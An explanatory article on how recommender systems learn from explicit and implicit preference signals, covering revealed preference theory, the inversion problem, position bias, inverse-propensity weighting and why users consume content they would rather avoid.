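# Explicit and implicit preference signals in recommender systems, and whether behaviour reveals what people want

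## What does a recommender assume when it learns from behaviour?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each person will see from a very large stock. Recommenders fill the YouTube home page, the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the rows of titles on Netflix and the suggestions in online shops. Nobody could search such stocks by hand, so the software has to estimate what each person wants, using two kinds of evidence. An implicit signal is evidence of preference that comes from behaviour, such as a click, time spent watching or a purchase. An explicit signal is evidence that a person gives on purpose about what they like or want, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a "show less" request.

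Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted user behaviour. This assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) puts it. YouTube's engineers at first thought a click was good evidence of satisfaction because, as YouTube explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch".

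### One video through the system

The code of most commercial recommenders is secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives an outline of their design, based on company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

A viewer opens a video app after work, and one of the videos it could show her is a twelve-minute guide to mending a bicycle gear. Automated filters have already removed items that break the platform's rules. The next step, candidate generation, cuts the remaining stock to a few hundred items that might plausibly interest her. On YouTube, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. A cut this large has to use little computation, so platforms often use a light model, roughly a small copy of the one that later ranks the candidates. The bicycle video may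 get through because people with similar viewing histories watched it.

The system then ranks the candidates using more complex models, trained on past records, that predict how likely this viewer is to click, like, comment on or share each video, and how long she will watch it. A formula called the value model combines these predictions with other scores into a single number for each video, and the system sorts the videos by that number. Finally, it adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole. Instagram, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same author. The bicycle video ends up third on her screen.

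A recommender that learns from behaviour records what a user does with each item, whether she watches a video for nine minutes and taps "like" or swipes it away after three seconds. *OneMall* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, turns each showing of an item to a user into one training example by joining what the system knew about the user and the item to what the user then did. YouTube's 2016 design was similar. According to a summary on the blog The Morning Paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), it treated clicked videos as positive examples, attached the watch time to each, and trained the model to predict expected watch time. The user's nine minutes of viewing therefore help decide what she and people like her see later, but the system doesn't record whether she was glad to have spent them.

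Newer designs change how systems produce recommendations more than they change the behavioural data the systems learn from. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model at Kuaishou that replaces the separate stages and handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps. Most such models still feed a conventional ranker. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists deployed systems that pass on between 100 and 1,500 candidates, and notes that even OneRec did best when a further model chose among its 512 suggestions. X relies even more on behaviour. Its published code, documented in xAI's *x-algorithm*, scores posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. The company has removed its hand-built features and most of its rules of thumb, so relevance comes from users' histories of likes, replies and shares.

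Chen and colleagues also show that treating unrecorded items as unwanted can make a recommender worse at predicting behaviour. Their training data record only one next item per user. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, the systems they studied treated all other suggestions as wrong whenever the recorded item was among the suggestions, even though similar users went on to choose many of the others. On a dataset of Amazon office products, this training improved the very top of the list but reduced the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the top 500 from 52.8% to 47.7%.

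### Sorting the signals

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven platforms. It uses finer categories than "explicit" and "implicit", and five of them bear on what a user wants.

| Kind of signal | What it records | Examples | Explicit or implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
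| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, watch time, comment, share, like | Mostly implicit; a like is explicit |
| User control | A setting or button that directly changes what the system recommends | "Not interested", follow, block, mute a word | Explicit |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one specific item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Explicit |
| User-level survey | An answer about the service or the user's experience as a whole | "Too many clickbait videos" on today's home page | Explicit |
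| Retention | Whether people keep coming back over weeks or months | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions | Implicit |

These signals differ in who provides them as well as in what they record. Platforms usually give surveys about individual items to a random sample of users, whereas clicks and control settings come from whoever chooses to act, and a small share of users accounts for most of them.

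The "like" button is hard to classify. Pressing it is a deliberate act of approval, and Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, class it with star ratings as explicit feedback. Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement. They considered calling it a control but decided against it because controls directly affect what appears in the feed, and because a like is a social gesture visible to other people. In a guide to its recommendations, YouTube puts viewing time under "engagement" and likes under "satisfaction", next to surveys.

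Most of this disagreement is about labels. "Explicit" describes the person's purpose, and "engagement" describes what the person did and to what, so a like is both. A harder problem is that a deliberate act can still be vague. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a clip in which an interviewer asks someone to choose between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo. A viewer likes the clip at the moment the answer is "Messi", but a model that treats the clip as one unit may conclude that the viewer wants more Ronaldo. The viewer explicitly liked only the clip, so the system has to infer any preference about footballers.

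It is also hard to separate explicit from implicit feedback by the user's purpose. Jannach and colleagues define explicit feedback by the user's intention to give the system an opinion, but note that people may give star ratings as reminders to themselves or to share their experiences with others. They end up describing a continuum between explicit and implicit feedback.

### Revealed preference

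Economists used choices as a stand-in for wants long before recommender systems did. Consumer theory had relied on utility, an inner quantity that nobody could measure with much confidence. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working from observable choices instead. Under his approach, if a shopper could have had either A or B and took A, an observer infers that the shopper prefers A to B. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference.

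Choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. The basic condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference: a person who picks A when B is available must never pick B when A is available, whatever the other options are. Suppose an app offers a viewer the same documentary and quiz show on Monday and Tuesday, and she picks the documentary on Monday and the quiz show on Tuesday. Her choices break the axiom, and no fixed, strict ranking of the two programmes can account for both. If the documentary had been missing on Tuesday, her choices would not have broken the axiom.

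A stronger version of the axiom also rules out circles, where someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases at known prices satisfies a slightly looser version of this condition exactly when there is a well-behaved utility function that every purchase maximises within the shopper's budget. An economist can then treat the shopper as if she were maximising that function.

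Neither the axiom nor Afriat's theorem implies that someone who chooses as if following a ranking is better off for those choices. A viewer who always taps the video with the brightest thumbnail is consistent, and the ranking her choices reveal is a ranking by brightness. Someone who opens the same political quarrel every night, in preference to anything else on offer, and regrets it every morning is consistent too. Concluding that their choices make them better off requires a separate assumption, that people choose what is good for them by their own standards, which choice data cannot establish.

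Inconsistent choices don't prove that someone made a mistake, either. The viewer who switched to the quiz show on Tuesday may have been in a different mood, or may have finished the documentary. The theory assumes that tastes stay the same throughout the period observed, but they often change over a week of evenings on a video app.

Economists still get useful answers from choice data when they ask a suitable question. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses choices on Netflix to estimate how much engagement a title adds, by comparing the catalogue with and without it. Even this analysis has to account for persistence, because someone who keeps watching crime dramas may have a stable taste for them or may have formed a habit from earlier viewing. A recommender needs much stronger assumptions to infer from the same record what will benefit the viewer. It also has weaker evidence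 than Samuelson's shopper provides, because clicking takes almost no effort and the recommender chose the options.

### From star ratings to behaviour

Early recommenders typically asked people for ratings, and the research field developed around large datasets in which each user had rated dozens of items. Ratings worked poorly in ordinary commerce. Jannach and colleagues note that on Amazon a few popular products attract many ratings while most of the catalogue has none, and that some things, such as possible new friends on a social network, are not suited to rating at all. Rating takes effort and some thought, and the person doing it may see no benefit. Many people also give stars for how good they think a film is, but a recommender needs to know how much they enjoyed it.

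Behavioural data have none of these drawbacks. They accumulate whenever anyone uses the service, in quantities no questionnaire could match, and they predict later behaviour very well. Xavier Amatriain, drawing on experience at Netflix, judged implicit signals better than explicit ones "almost always". But a platform usually decides which signal is better by running an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions of the service and compares what they do. This gives behavioural data an advantage, because the test also measures behaviour.

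Behavioural signals are ambiguous in ways that a rating is not. A long time on a page can mean interest, confusion or an interruption, and someone who bought a product may have wanted it for a friend or been disappointed when it arrived. Most behavioural signals record what people chose and give little evidence of what they disliked.

YouTube has run into several of these problems. In 2008 it ranked videos by overall popularity. It later treated clicks as evidence of satisfaction, until it learned in 2011 that people did not always watch the videos they clicked on. Someone looking for tennis highlights might click through several videos with misleading thumbnails before finding the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later wish they had skipped. The company then brought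 back star ratings as a check on behaviour. It asks samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and now counts only the time spent on videos that earn four or five as "valued watchtime". A YouTube director named Beaupré described the company's current view in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*: "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value."

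### The objection to "behaviorism"

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) criticised the doctrine behind the shift towards implicit data, which they named behaviourism after the school of psychology that studied only observable conduct. They saw this doctrine in the preference for implicit data over ratings, in judging systems by A/B tests without asking users anything, and in ignoring what people said whenever it disagreed with what they did.

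Their case rests partly on respect for users. Every recommender has values built into it, most visibly in the measure it optimises. Choosing to optimise sales or clicks is a judgement about what a good recommendation is, and users who have no say in that judgement can only take the service or leave it. They also make a practical argument that behaviour may reflect a lack of decent alternatives, and that a designer who follows it closely may make quick gains but miss long-term satisfaction. They cite a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure was whether people watched films, which could not distinguish a subscriber who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

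Users sometimes say one thing and do another, such as asking for more documentaries but watching quiz shows. Perhaps the user misjudges their own wants, in which case following behaviour will give good recommendations. Or perhaps the user is unhappy with the behaviour and would like to change it, in which case recommendations based on past actions entrench it. The log looks the same in both cases.

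Ekstrand and Willemsen did not dispute that behavioural data work better than explicit input in most existing applications. They argued for explicit input where people want to change their behaviour, such as by eating better, saving energy or widening their taste in music. They offered little evidence that it improves ordinary recommendations, beyond a news recommender called Buzzr that gave more useful results when it considered users' feed subscriptions. The paper is best read as an argument about what behavioural data leave out, and how often the omission does harm was still an open question.

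### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) made the objection more precise in *The Inversion Problem*. They argue that a recommender predicts an action, while its designers hope to learn a mental state, such as whether the person likes the item. They call inferring the mental state from the action "inversion", and it is a different task from prediction.

Their illustration is a "smart pantry" that watches what a household eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by buying only small bags. The pantry sees the small bags disappear and sends large ones. Its predictions are excellent, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. (Why people act against their own wishes is a subject in itself; the pantry needs only the fact that they sometimes do.)

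Collecting more behavioural data does not separate what people value from what tempts them. Suppose the chance that someone clicks on an item rises with the sum v + t, where v is how much they value it on reflection and t is how strongly it tempts them at that moment. A valuable item with little pull and a worthless one with a strong pull can then have the same click rate. More clicks give a more precise estimate of the sum, but not of v or t separately. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this problem to that of a submarine commander interpreting sonar echoes. The commander can convert echo times into distances only because the speed of sound in water is known from physics. Interpreting behavioural data likewise requires a theory of how mental states produce actions, or evidence from outside the log.

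Predicting more things at once doesn't help either. Kuaishou's engineers report hundreds of competing goals in their system and concede that nobody has defined well what a "good" recommendation is. Balancing many objectives is a real engineering problem, but solving it can't make up for missing data about what matters.

A platform that aims only for engagement has no inversion problem, because predicting engagement is enough. YouTube, however, tells its creators that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction is a mental state, so YouTube does have the problem. The gap between engagement and what users want is visible on at least one large service, X, whose "For You" feed Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According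 to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the feed's ranking treats outrage as a sign of interest.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing more automatic actions with more deliberate ones, so that a platform treats content with suspicion if many people click on it but few read it in full. This comparison has limits, because even the most deliberate recorded action may be biased, and estimating what someone would choose after full consideration requires a mathematical model that psychologists have mostly not yet developed. They also suggest that a platform carefully survey a small group, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply that relation to everyone else. This works as long as the relation is stable and the answers are a reasonably accurate measure of the mental state in question.

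The paper's pantry is fictional, and its claim that inversion problems may be more common than pure prediction problems rests largely on how easily the four researchers could think of examples. They also concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and some philosophers would question whether there is a single true preference. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) points out that widely used public recommender datasets such as MIND and KuaiRec contain rich records of interaction but no evidence about users' attitudes. A researcher who has only those records therefore cannot test how well behaviour tracks attitudes.

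*MTRec* (2025) uses behaviour alone to estimate a hidden "mental reward", which represents a user's overall satisfaction with each item. It assumes that users act to maximise their accumulated mental reward. Revealed preference relies on a similar assumption, which is why it is a doubtful guide to welfare. For users who do behave this way, the method may recover something that click rates miss. But it would probably overestimate the satisfaction of someone who keeps eating Doritos and wishes they didn't.

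## What does a choice show when the options are limited?

Samuelson's shopper could have had either A or B, but the viewer who watched the bicycle video could choose only from what the app showed her. Researchers call the set of items a system shows a person "exposure". Her click is evidence that she preferred the bicycle video to whatever else she noticed at that moment. It is not evidence about the videos she was never shown, because the record has no click for those whether she would have loved or hated them.

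Netflix had about 7,000 titles available in the United States in October 2025. Most users who act on its recommendations choose from the first five titles in each of the first five rows, and nearly all the viewing that recommendations produce comes from the first hundred titles. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that recommending a title to an average user triples their chance of watching it.

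Choices on Netflix are still informative, because the chance is small to begin with. The same model compares the people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't get the recommendation. Of the difference in viewing, 51.3% comes from people's existing inclination to watch the title, 41.9% from recommendations having more effect on the people Netflix picks for them, and only 6.8% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. This split assumes that, once the model accounts for what Netflix knows about users and titles, the remaining variation in what it shows is as good as random. The model's predictions of how viewers switch between types of title correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment, which is decent support for the model.

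### The top of the list

People also pay unequal attention to the items that reach the screen. Joachims, Granka and colleagues measured this with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), using Google search results rather than recommendations. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to find the answers to ten questions, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Attention fell after the second result, and again around the sixth, where they had to scroll.

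To test whether Google had simply put the better result first, the researchers ran a second study with 22 students and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. The researchers then looked at searches where a student clicked only one of the top two results. In Google's own order, the first result received 19 of 20 clicks when the judges preferred it, and the second received 2 of 7 when they preferred that one. In the swapped order, the second result received 7 of 17 clicks when the judges preferred it. The counts are small, but in both conditions students favoured the top result even when the judges thought it was worse. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias. It is one part of position bias, the general tendency to interact with whatever is at the top of a list. A recommender that trains on such clicks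 can keep an item at the top because it was already there.

Whether people click on an item also depends on the other items in the list. For a third group, the researchers reversed the list so that the worst results came first. These students still clicked, though somewhat less often, and they chose poorer results. A click therefore means something like "the best of what I looked at", and the standard it implies falls when the list gets worse.

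The study also found a safer way to read clicks. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, we can infer that they preferred the third, since they probably saw both. These inferences agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges. This is close to revealed preference as Samuelson meant it, because it compares a chosen option with one the person considered. However, the method produces only comparisons that contradict the order on the screen. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) notes that a system that learns from these comparisons tends to reverse its own ranking.

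### Pictures, defaults and shared accounts

People choose a search result after seeing a title and a few lines of text. On a video service, they choose after seeing a picture and perhaps a short preview, which the service also selects. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix picks artwork for each title and each member. In an A/B test lasting at least four weeks, a better method of picking the artwork raised the company's main measure of discovery by 0.127%. The gain was small, but the test compared two personalised methods, so it does not measure how much the picture matters overall. It also does not show whether the new pictures informed people better or just attracted them more.

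Defaults also make viewing data harder to interpret. Netflix previews start playing while a member browses, and on many services the next video begins unless the viewer stops it. Someone who has left the room then accumulates watch time without choosing anything. If a platform counts those minutes as a preference, it mistakes the effect of the default for interest in the video. To separate the two, it would have to compare how much people watch the same videos with autoplay on and off.

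The choices on a shared account may come from more than one person. Suppose a father always picks a thriller over a cartoon at night, and his daughter always picks the cartoon over the thriller in the morning. Each of them is consistent, but their combined choices break the weak axiom. A recommender may model the account holder as having broad or changeable tastes. Netflix selects its artwork by profile, which avoids the problem only if everyone in the household uses their own profile.

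### The ratings nobody gave

Explicit signals also have gaps, and the gaps follow a pattern. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), they compared 5,400 listeners' ratings of these songs with ratings the same people had already chosen to give. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate.

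The ratings differed because the selection of songs differed, not simply because the listeners had become harsher. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song on both occasions, and the two ratings mostly agreed. LaunchCast listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, and they also chose which songs to rate. When asked how often they rated songs they loved, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, which means that the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

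This can make a bad recommender look better than a good one, as Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed with a simulation in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They built a complete table of film ratings, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings far more likely to appear than low ones. They tested two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for a batch of one-star films. The other made the same number of errors with four-star films, which is much less serious.

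| Average error, in stars | Mistakes one-star films for five-star | Mistakes four-star films for five-star |
|---|---|---|
| On all ratings | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| On revealed ratings only | 0.011 | 0.173 |

The first predictor scores much better on the revealed ratings because most of the one-star ratings that would have exposed its errors are missing. A company that relied on this test would choose the system that recommends films people hate.

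### Correcting for what people saw

A platform can correct for some of this if it knows how likely people were to notice each item. Suppose a feed shows item A 1,000 times in its top slot, which 80% of people look at, and item B 1,000 times in its bottom slot, which 20% look at.

| | Item A (top slot) | Item B (bottom slot) |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 120 | 60 |
| Click rate | 12% | 6% |
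| People who looked | 800 | 200 |
| Click rate among those who looked | 15% | 30% |

A got twice as many clicks as B, but among people who looked at each item, the share who clicked was twice as high for B. This reversal depends on how many people looked at the bottom slot. If 40% did, both items would have been clicked by 15% of the people who looked at them, and if more did, A would still be ahead.

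Weighting the clicks can also make the same correction. A click in the top slot counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 clicks, and a click in the bottom slot counts as 1/0.2, or 5. That gives A 150 clicks per thousand showings and B 300. This method is called inverse-propensity scoring because it divides by the propensity, which is the probability that an outcome enters the record.

Schnabel and colleagues give the general form. Let there be U users and I items, and let δ(u,i) be the quantity of interest for user u and item i, such as the error in a predicted rating. Let P(u,i) be the probability of observing that pair. The estimate of the average over all pairs is then

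estimate = 1/(U × I) × the sum of δ(u,i) / P(u,i) over the observed pairs.

A pair with a one-in-five chance of appearing counts five times when it appears, so on average it contributes the same amount as it would in a complete table. In the film simulation, this estimate recovered the true errors of both predictors.

These weights also improved predictions of real ratings. When Schnabel and colleagues used them to train a recommender on the LaunchCast data, its mean squared error on randomly chosen songs fell from 1.891 to 0.989. On a smaller dataset, in which 290 online workers rated coats from a mock shop, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

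To interpret clicks on a ranked list, a platform needs to know how often people look at each position. The 2016 paper by Joachims and colleagues describes a simple way to estimate this, tested on a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. Moving a result didn't change its relevance, so any change in its click rate reflected the position. By this measure, people looked at the least-seen position about 12% as often as the top one, so a click there should count roughly eight times as much.

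They also ran simulations in which a ranker that ignored position bias hardly improved as it received more clicks, while the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on complete human judgements. More data reduces random error, but not systematic error such as position bias.

### Where the correction fails

Many datasets record what people did but not what they saw, so researchers have to guess the propensities. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026), for example, assumes that a user might also have seen items similar to the recorded one, popular items, or the same item at a slightly different time. These guesses are reasonable, but the data can't confirm them because it doesn't show what users saw. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating a small propensity did little harm, while underestimating one could do a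 lot, because it inflates the weight on a few clicks.

Weighting cannot help with an item that the system never showed, because the item has no clicks to weight and a propensity of zero. Propensities close to zero cause similar trouble. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a case at Netflix, which wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment kept members subscribed. The vast majority of members had a tiny estimated chance of trying it. The remedy was to drop everyone whose estimated chance was below 10% or above 90%. That makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to the people who remain.

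Large weights also magnify random variation in clicks. In the example above, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for A's corrected rate and 3.8 for B's, even though the feed showed both items equally often. If only 1% of people looked at the bottom slot, each click there would count as a hundred. Engineers therefore often cap the weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier. Joachims and colleagues found that, with small datasets, ignoring position bias could work better than correcting for it without a cap.

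A platform can avoid unknown and zero propensities by choosing some recommendations at random and recording the probability of each choice. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) note in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* that this gives users worse recommendations. The Netflix demand model predicts that fully random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%.

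Even with perfect propensities, the method recovers what people would have clicked, which may differ from what they want. The 2016 paper allows for mistaken clicks, and its proof still holds if people click at the same rate on every irrelevant item they see. A misleading thumbnail violates that condition by attracting extra clicks to one item. If B is a dull video with a lurid thumbnail, the correction raises its score from 6% to 30% and moves it up the feed. In terms of the inversion problem, the correction gives a better estimate of v + t, the sum of value and temptation, but cannot separate the two.

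### Netflix's counterfactual framework

Netflix routinely makes this kind of correction in its measurements. Kong and colleagues report that it chooses artwork at random, with known odds, for a small fraction of traffic so that it can log each propensity (the probability of showing a given image) exactly. They call this the "single most important ingredient" in offline measurements that match the results of live tests.

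*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider framework that several of Netflix's recommender systems use. A good title can have a low click rate because a new model places it badly, which is a practical difficulty for the people who make and arrange content. The researchers therefore ask how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender replaced it with the next-best one.

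Researchers have estimated an item's contribution to engagement without removing it, using records from a system that explores by choosing items with known probabilities. They simulate a second system that makes the same choices, except that it takes the runner-up wherever the item being measured would have come first. They then select the records in which the item shown matches the simulated choice, weight each by the inverse of the probability that its item was shown, and calculate the average engagement. The difference in average engagement between the two systems is the item's contribution.

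One way to measure how much a row of titles on the home page contributes to engagement is to multiply the engagement it adds when it is eligible to appear by how often it is eligible. A row for fans of Korean cooking shows might add a lot on a few home pages, while a row of new releases might add a little on most of them. A raw count of views would not show that difference.

Guo and colleagues checked the row estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix actually removed rows. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.82). That is strong agreement, though the tests were few and all on one company's home page. In another case, one item's contribution dropped suddenly, which led engineers to discover that the system was misattributing the positive signals it should have learned from.

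The paper's stated aim is to separate "content quality" from the behaviour of the model. It measures a reward such as clicks or retention, so "quality" here means an item's ability to produce engagement that a substitute would not. The framework deals well with exposure and position, but it does not cover whether members are glad they watched.

### Staying because everyone else is there

Some limits on choice come from outside the app. A student may open TikTok every day because her friends use it and she would be left out if she stopped. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether people in this position value the service itself. They ran experiments with more than 1,000 students at American colleges, using a payment scheme that made it in the students' interest to state their true price.

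The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate in return for money. Finally, they asked how much users would accept, or pay, to have all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own.

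| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
| Quit when others have been asked to quit | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
| Everyone quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and by that measure both apps are valuable. The last row has the opposite sign. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for a collective shutdown. Together, the two TikTok averages imply that, compared with a world without the app, using it is worth about −$24 and staying off it while others use it about −$79. So joining is sensible for each student, even though most of them would rather the app were gone. Students can be caught in this trap without any lapse of self-control,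 which is a separate reason why people use things they would rather not.

When the researchers asked such users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. People who stay away are worse off too. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the average payment for shutting down TikTok on campus rose from $24 to $43 when the calculation included students who didn't use it.

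The students' answers may have reflected a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with map apps, and found that users on average wanted those to continue existing. This is evidence against a general hostility to technology, although students could still resent social media in particular. A more serious limitation is that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to consider quitting may like the apps less than others do. The dollar figures may therefore not hold for users in general, but they do show that people can use a product heavily and still wish it didn't exist.

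Better logging would not reveal this to a platform. These students know about the app and what it offers, and they choose it, so there is no missing exposure to correct. An ordinary A/B test would not detect it either, because it changes the service for some users while nearly everyone else stays. Students gave the $55 answer for that situation, not for the one in which they would pay $24 to be rid of the app.

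## Why do people consume what they would rather not?

The students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok were choosing sensibly, given what their friends did. But people also watch things they would rather not when nobody else is involved. A viewer in bed at eleven at night might play one more video for any of several reasons, and the log would record the same view in each case. The preview may have caught her just as she meant to stop (impulse). She may open the app every time she gets into bed, whatever is on it (habit). She may be too tired to look for something better (fatigue). Or the video may belong to a series she used to love but has now seen too much of (satiation).

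### Films that people order and don't watch

Impulse is easiest to detect when people make the same choice twice, once for later and once for now. Quickflix, an Australian DVD service, recorded both choices. Its customers kept an ordered queue of films, and the company posted the next one whenever they returned a disc. On the most popular plan, they paid a flat fee, kept up to three films at a time and owed no late fees. Customers chose films for some future evening when they added them to the queue, then chose again on the night when they picked a disc to play.

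Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 of these customers over four months in 2006. They distinguished "should" films, whose benefits are mostly long-term, from "want" films, which mostly give immediate pleasure. Volunteers rated a sample of films on both scales, and the researchers used each film's genre, age and other details to estimate scores for the whole catalogue. The strongest "should" film was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea. *Alien vs. Predator* was near the "want" end.

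Customers held "should" films longer, as they would if they were putting off watching them. The model predicts that the same customer would hold *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers ordered two films one after the other, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% of the time if it was less of one.

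These effects are small, and only 55% of customers showed the holding pattern. But the measure was imprecise, because the researchers had to estimate most of the films' scores and knew when discs were returned but not when customers watched them. Some customers may have been waiting for a free evening to watch a demanding film, which would be good planning rather than a lapse. Milkman and colleagues reply that the delay shrank as customers gained experience, which shouldn't have happened if they had been planning well all along. This makes the planning explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

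Customers' queues and viewing records both reflect behaviour, but they indicate different preferences. A service that learned only from viewing would underestimate how much its customers wanted documentaries when they planned ahead.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between wanting something and liking it. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* found that how much young adults said they wanted to use social networks was associated with how often they checked them, even after accounting for how much they liked them. This finding is correlational and relies on self-reported wanting, so it is weaker evidence than the rentals.

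### A user with two systems

Three of the four researchers who devised the smart pantry had already described this kind of conflict mathematically. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user who works through a stream of items under the control of two systems. Each item has a probability p of engaging the impulsive system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective system 2 decides whether to continue. The researchers call p "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another potato chip.

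Each item is worth v on average to system 2 while the user is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth 1 spent elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until she reaches one that doesn't hook her.

A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item gives her a net gain of v − 1. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her the 1 she could have had elsewhere. So, for a user who visits,

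expected net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The wanted part is then ten items long and worth 5.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 if she visited | 0, because she stays away | −0.7 if she visited |

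System 2 opens the app only if it expects a gain. Once p passes 5/6, or about 0.83, the expected value is negative and the user quits. A company that gradually made its videos more moreish would see average sessions lengthen from 10 items to 15 and then drop to zero. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

The model assumes that the user can predict her own behaviour, and she quits at the right moment only if she can. If she believed p was 0.8 when it was really 0.85, she would expect to gain 1 from each visit but actually lose 0.7, and she would keep coming back.

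### When more engagement is good for users

Sessions can also lengthen because the videos hold the user's interest for longer, which means a higher q. The next table compares the two causes, again starting from v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.

| Average session | Net value if videos became more moreish | Net value if interest lasted longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 5 | 5 |
| 11 items | 4 | 5.5 |
| 14 items | 1 | 7 |

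A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell whether users want to spend that time or would rather not. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that cares only about its users' welfare, to show that the problem would remain even if advertising revenue had no influence.

Such a company can't set p, q or v directly. It changes things it can observe, such as the mix of genres, and the three hidden quantities change with them. The researchers call the set of combinations it can reach its "content manifold". Whether more engagement means more welfare depends on the shape of that set, and the relationship can change as engagement rises. Suppose the more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. With q still at 0.9, the user's net value peaks at about 9.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. A company maximising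 session length would raise p to 0.93, at which point sessions would average 24 items and the user's net value would be zero.

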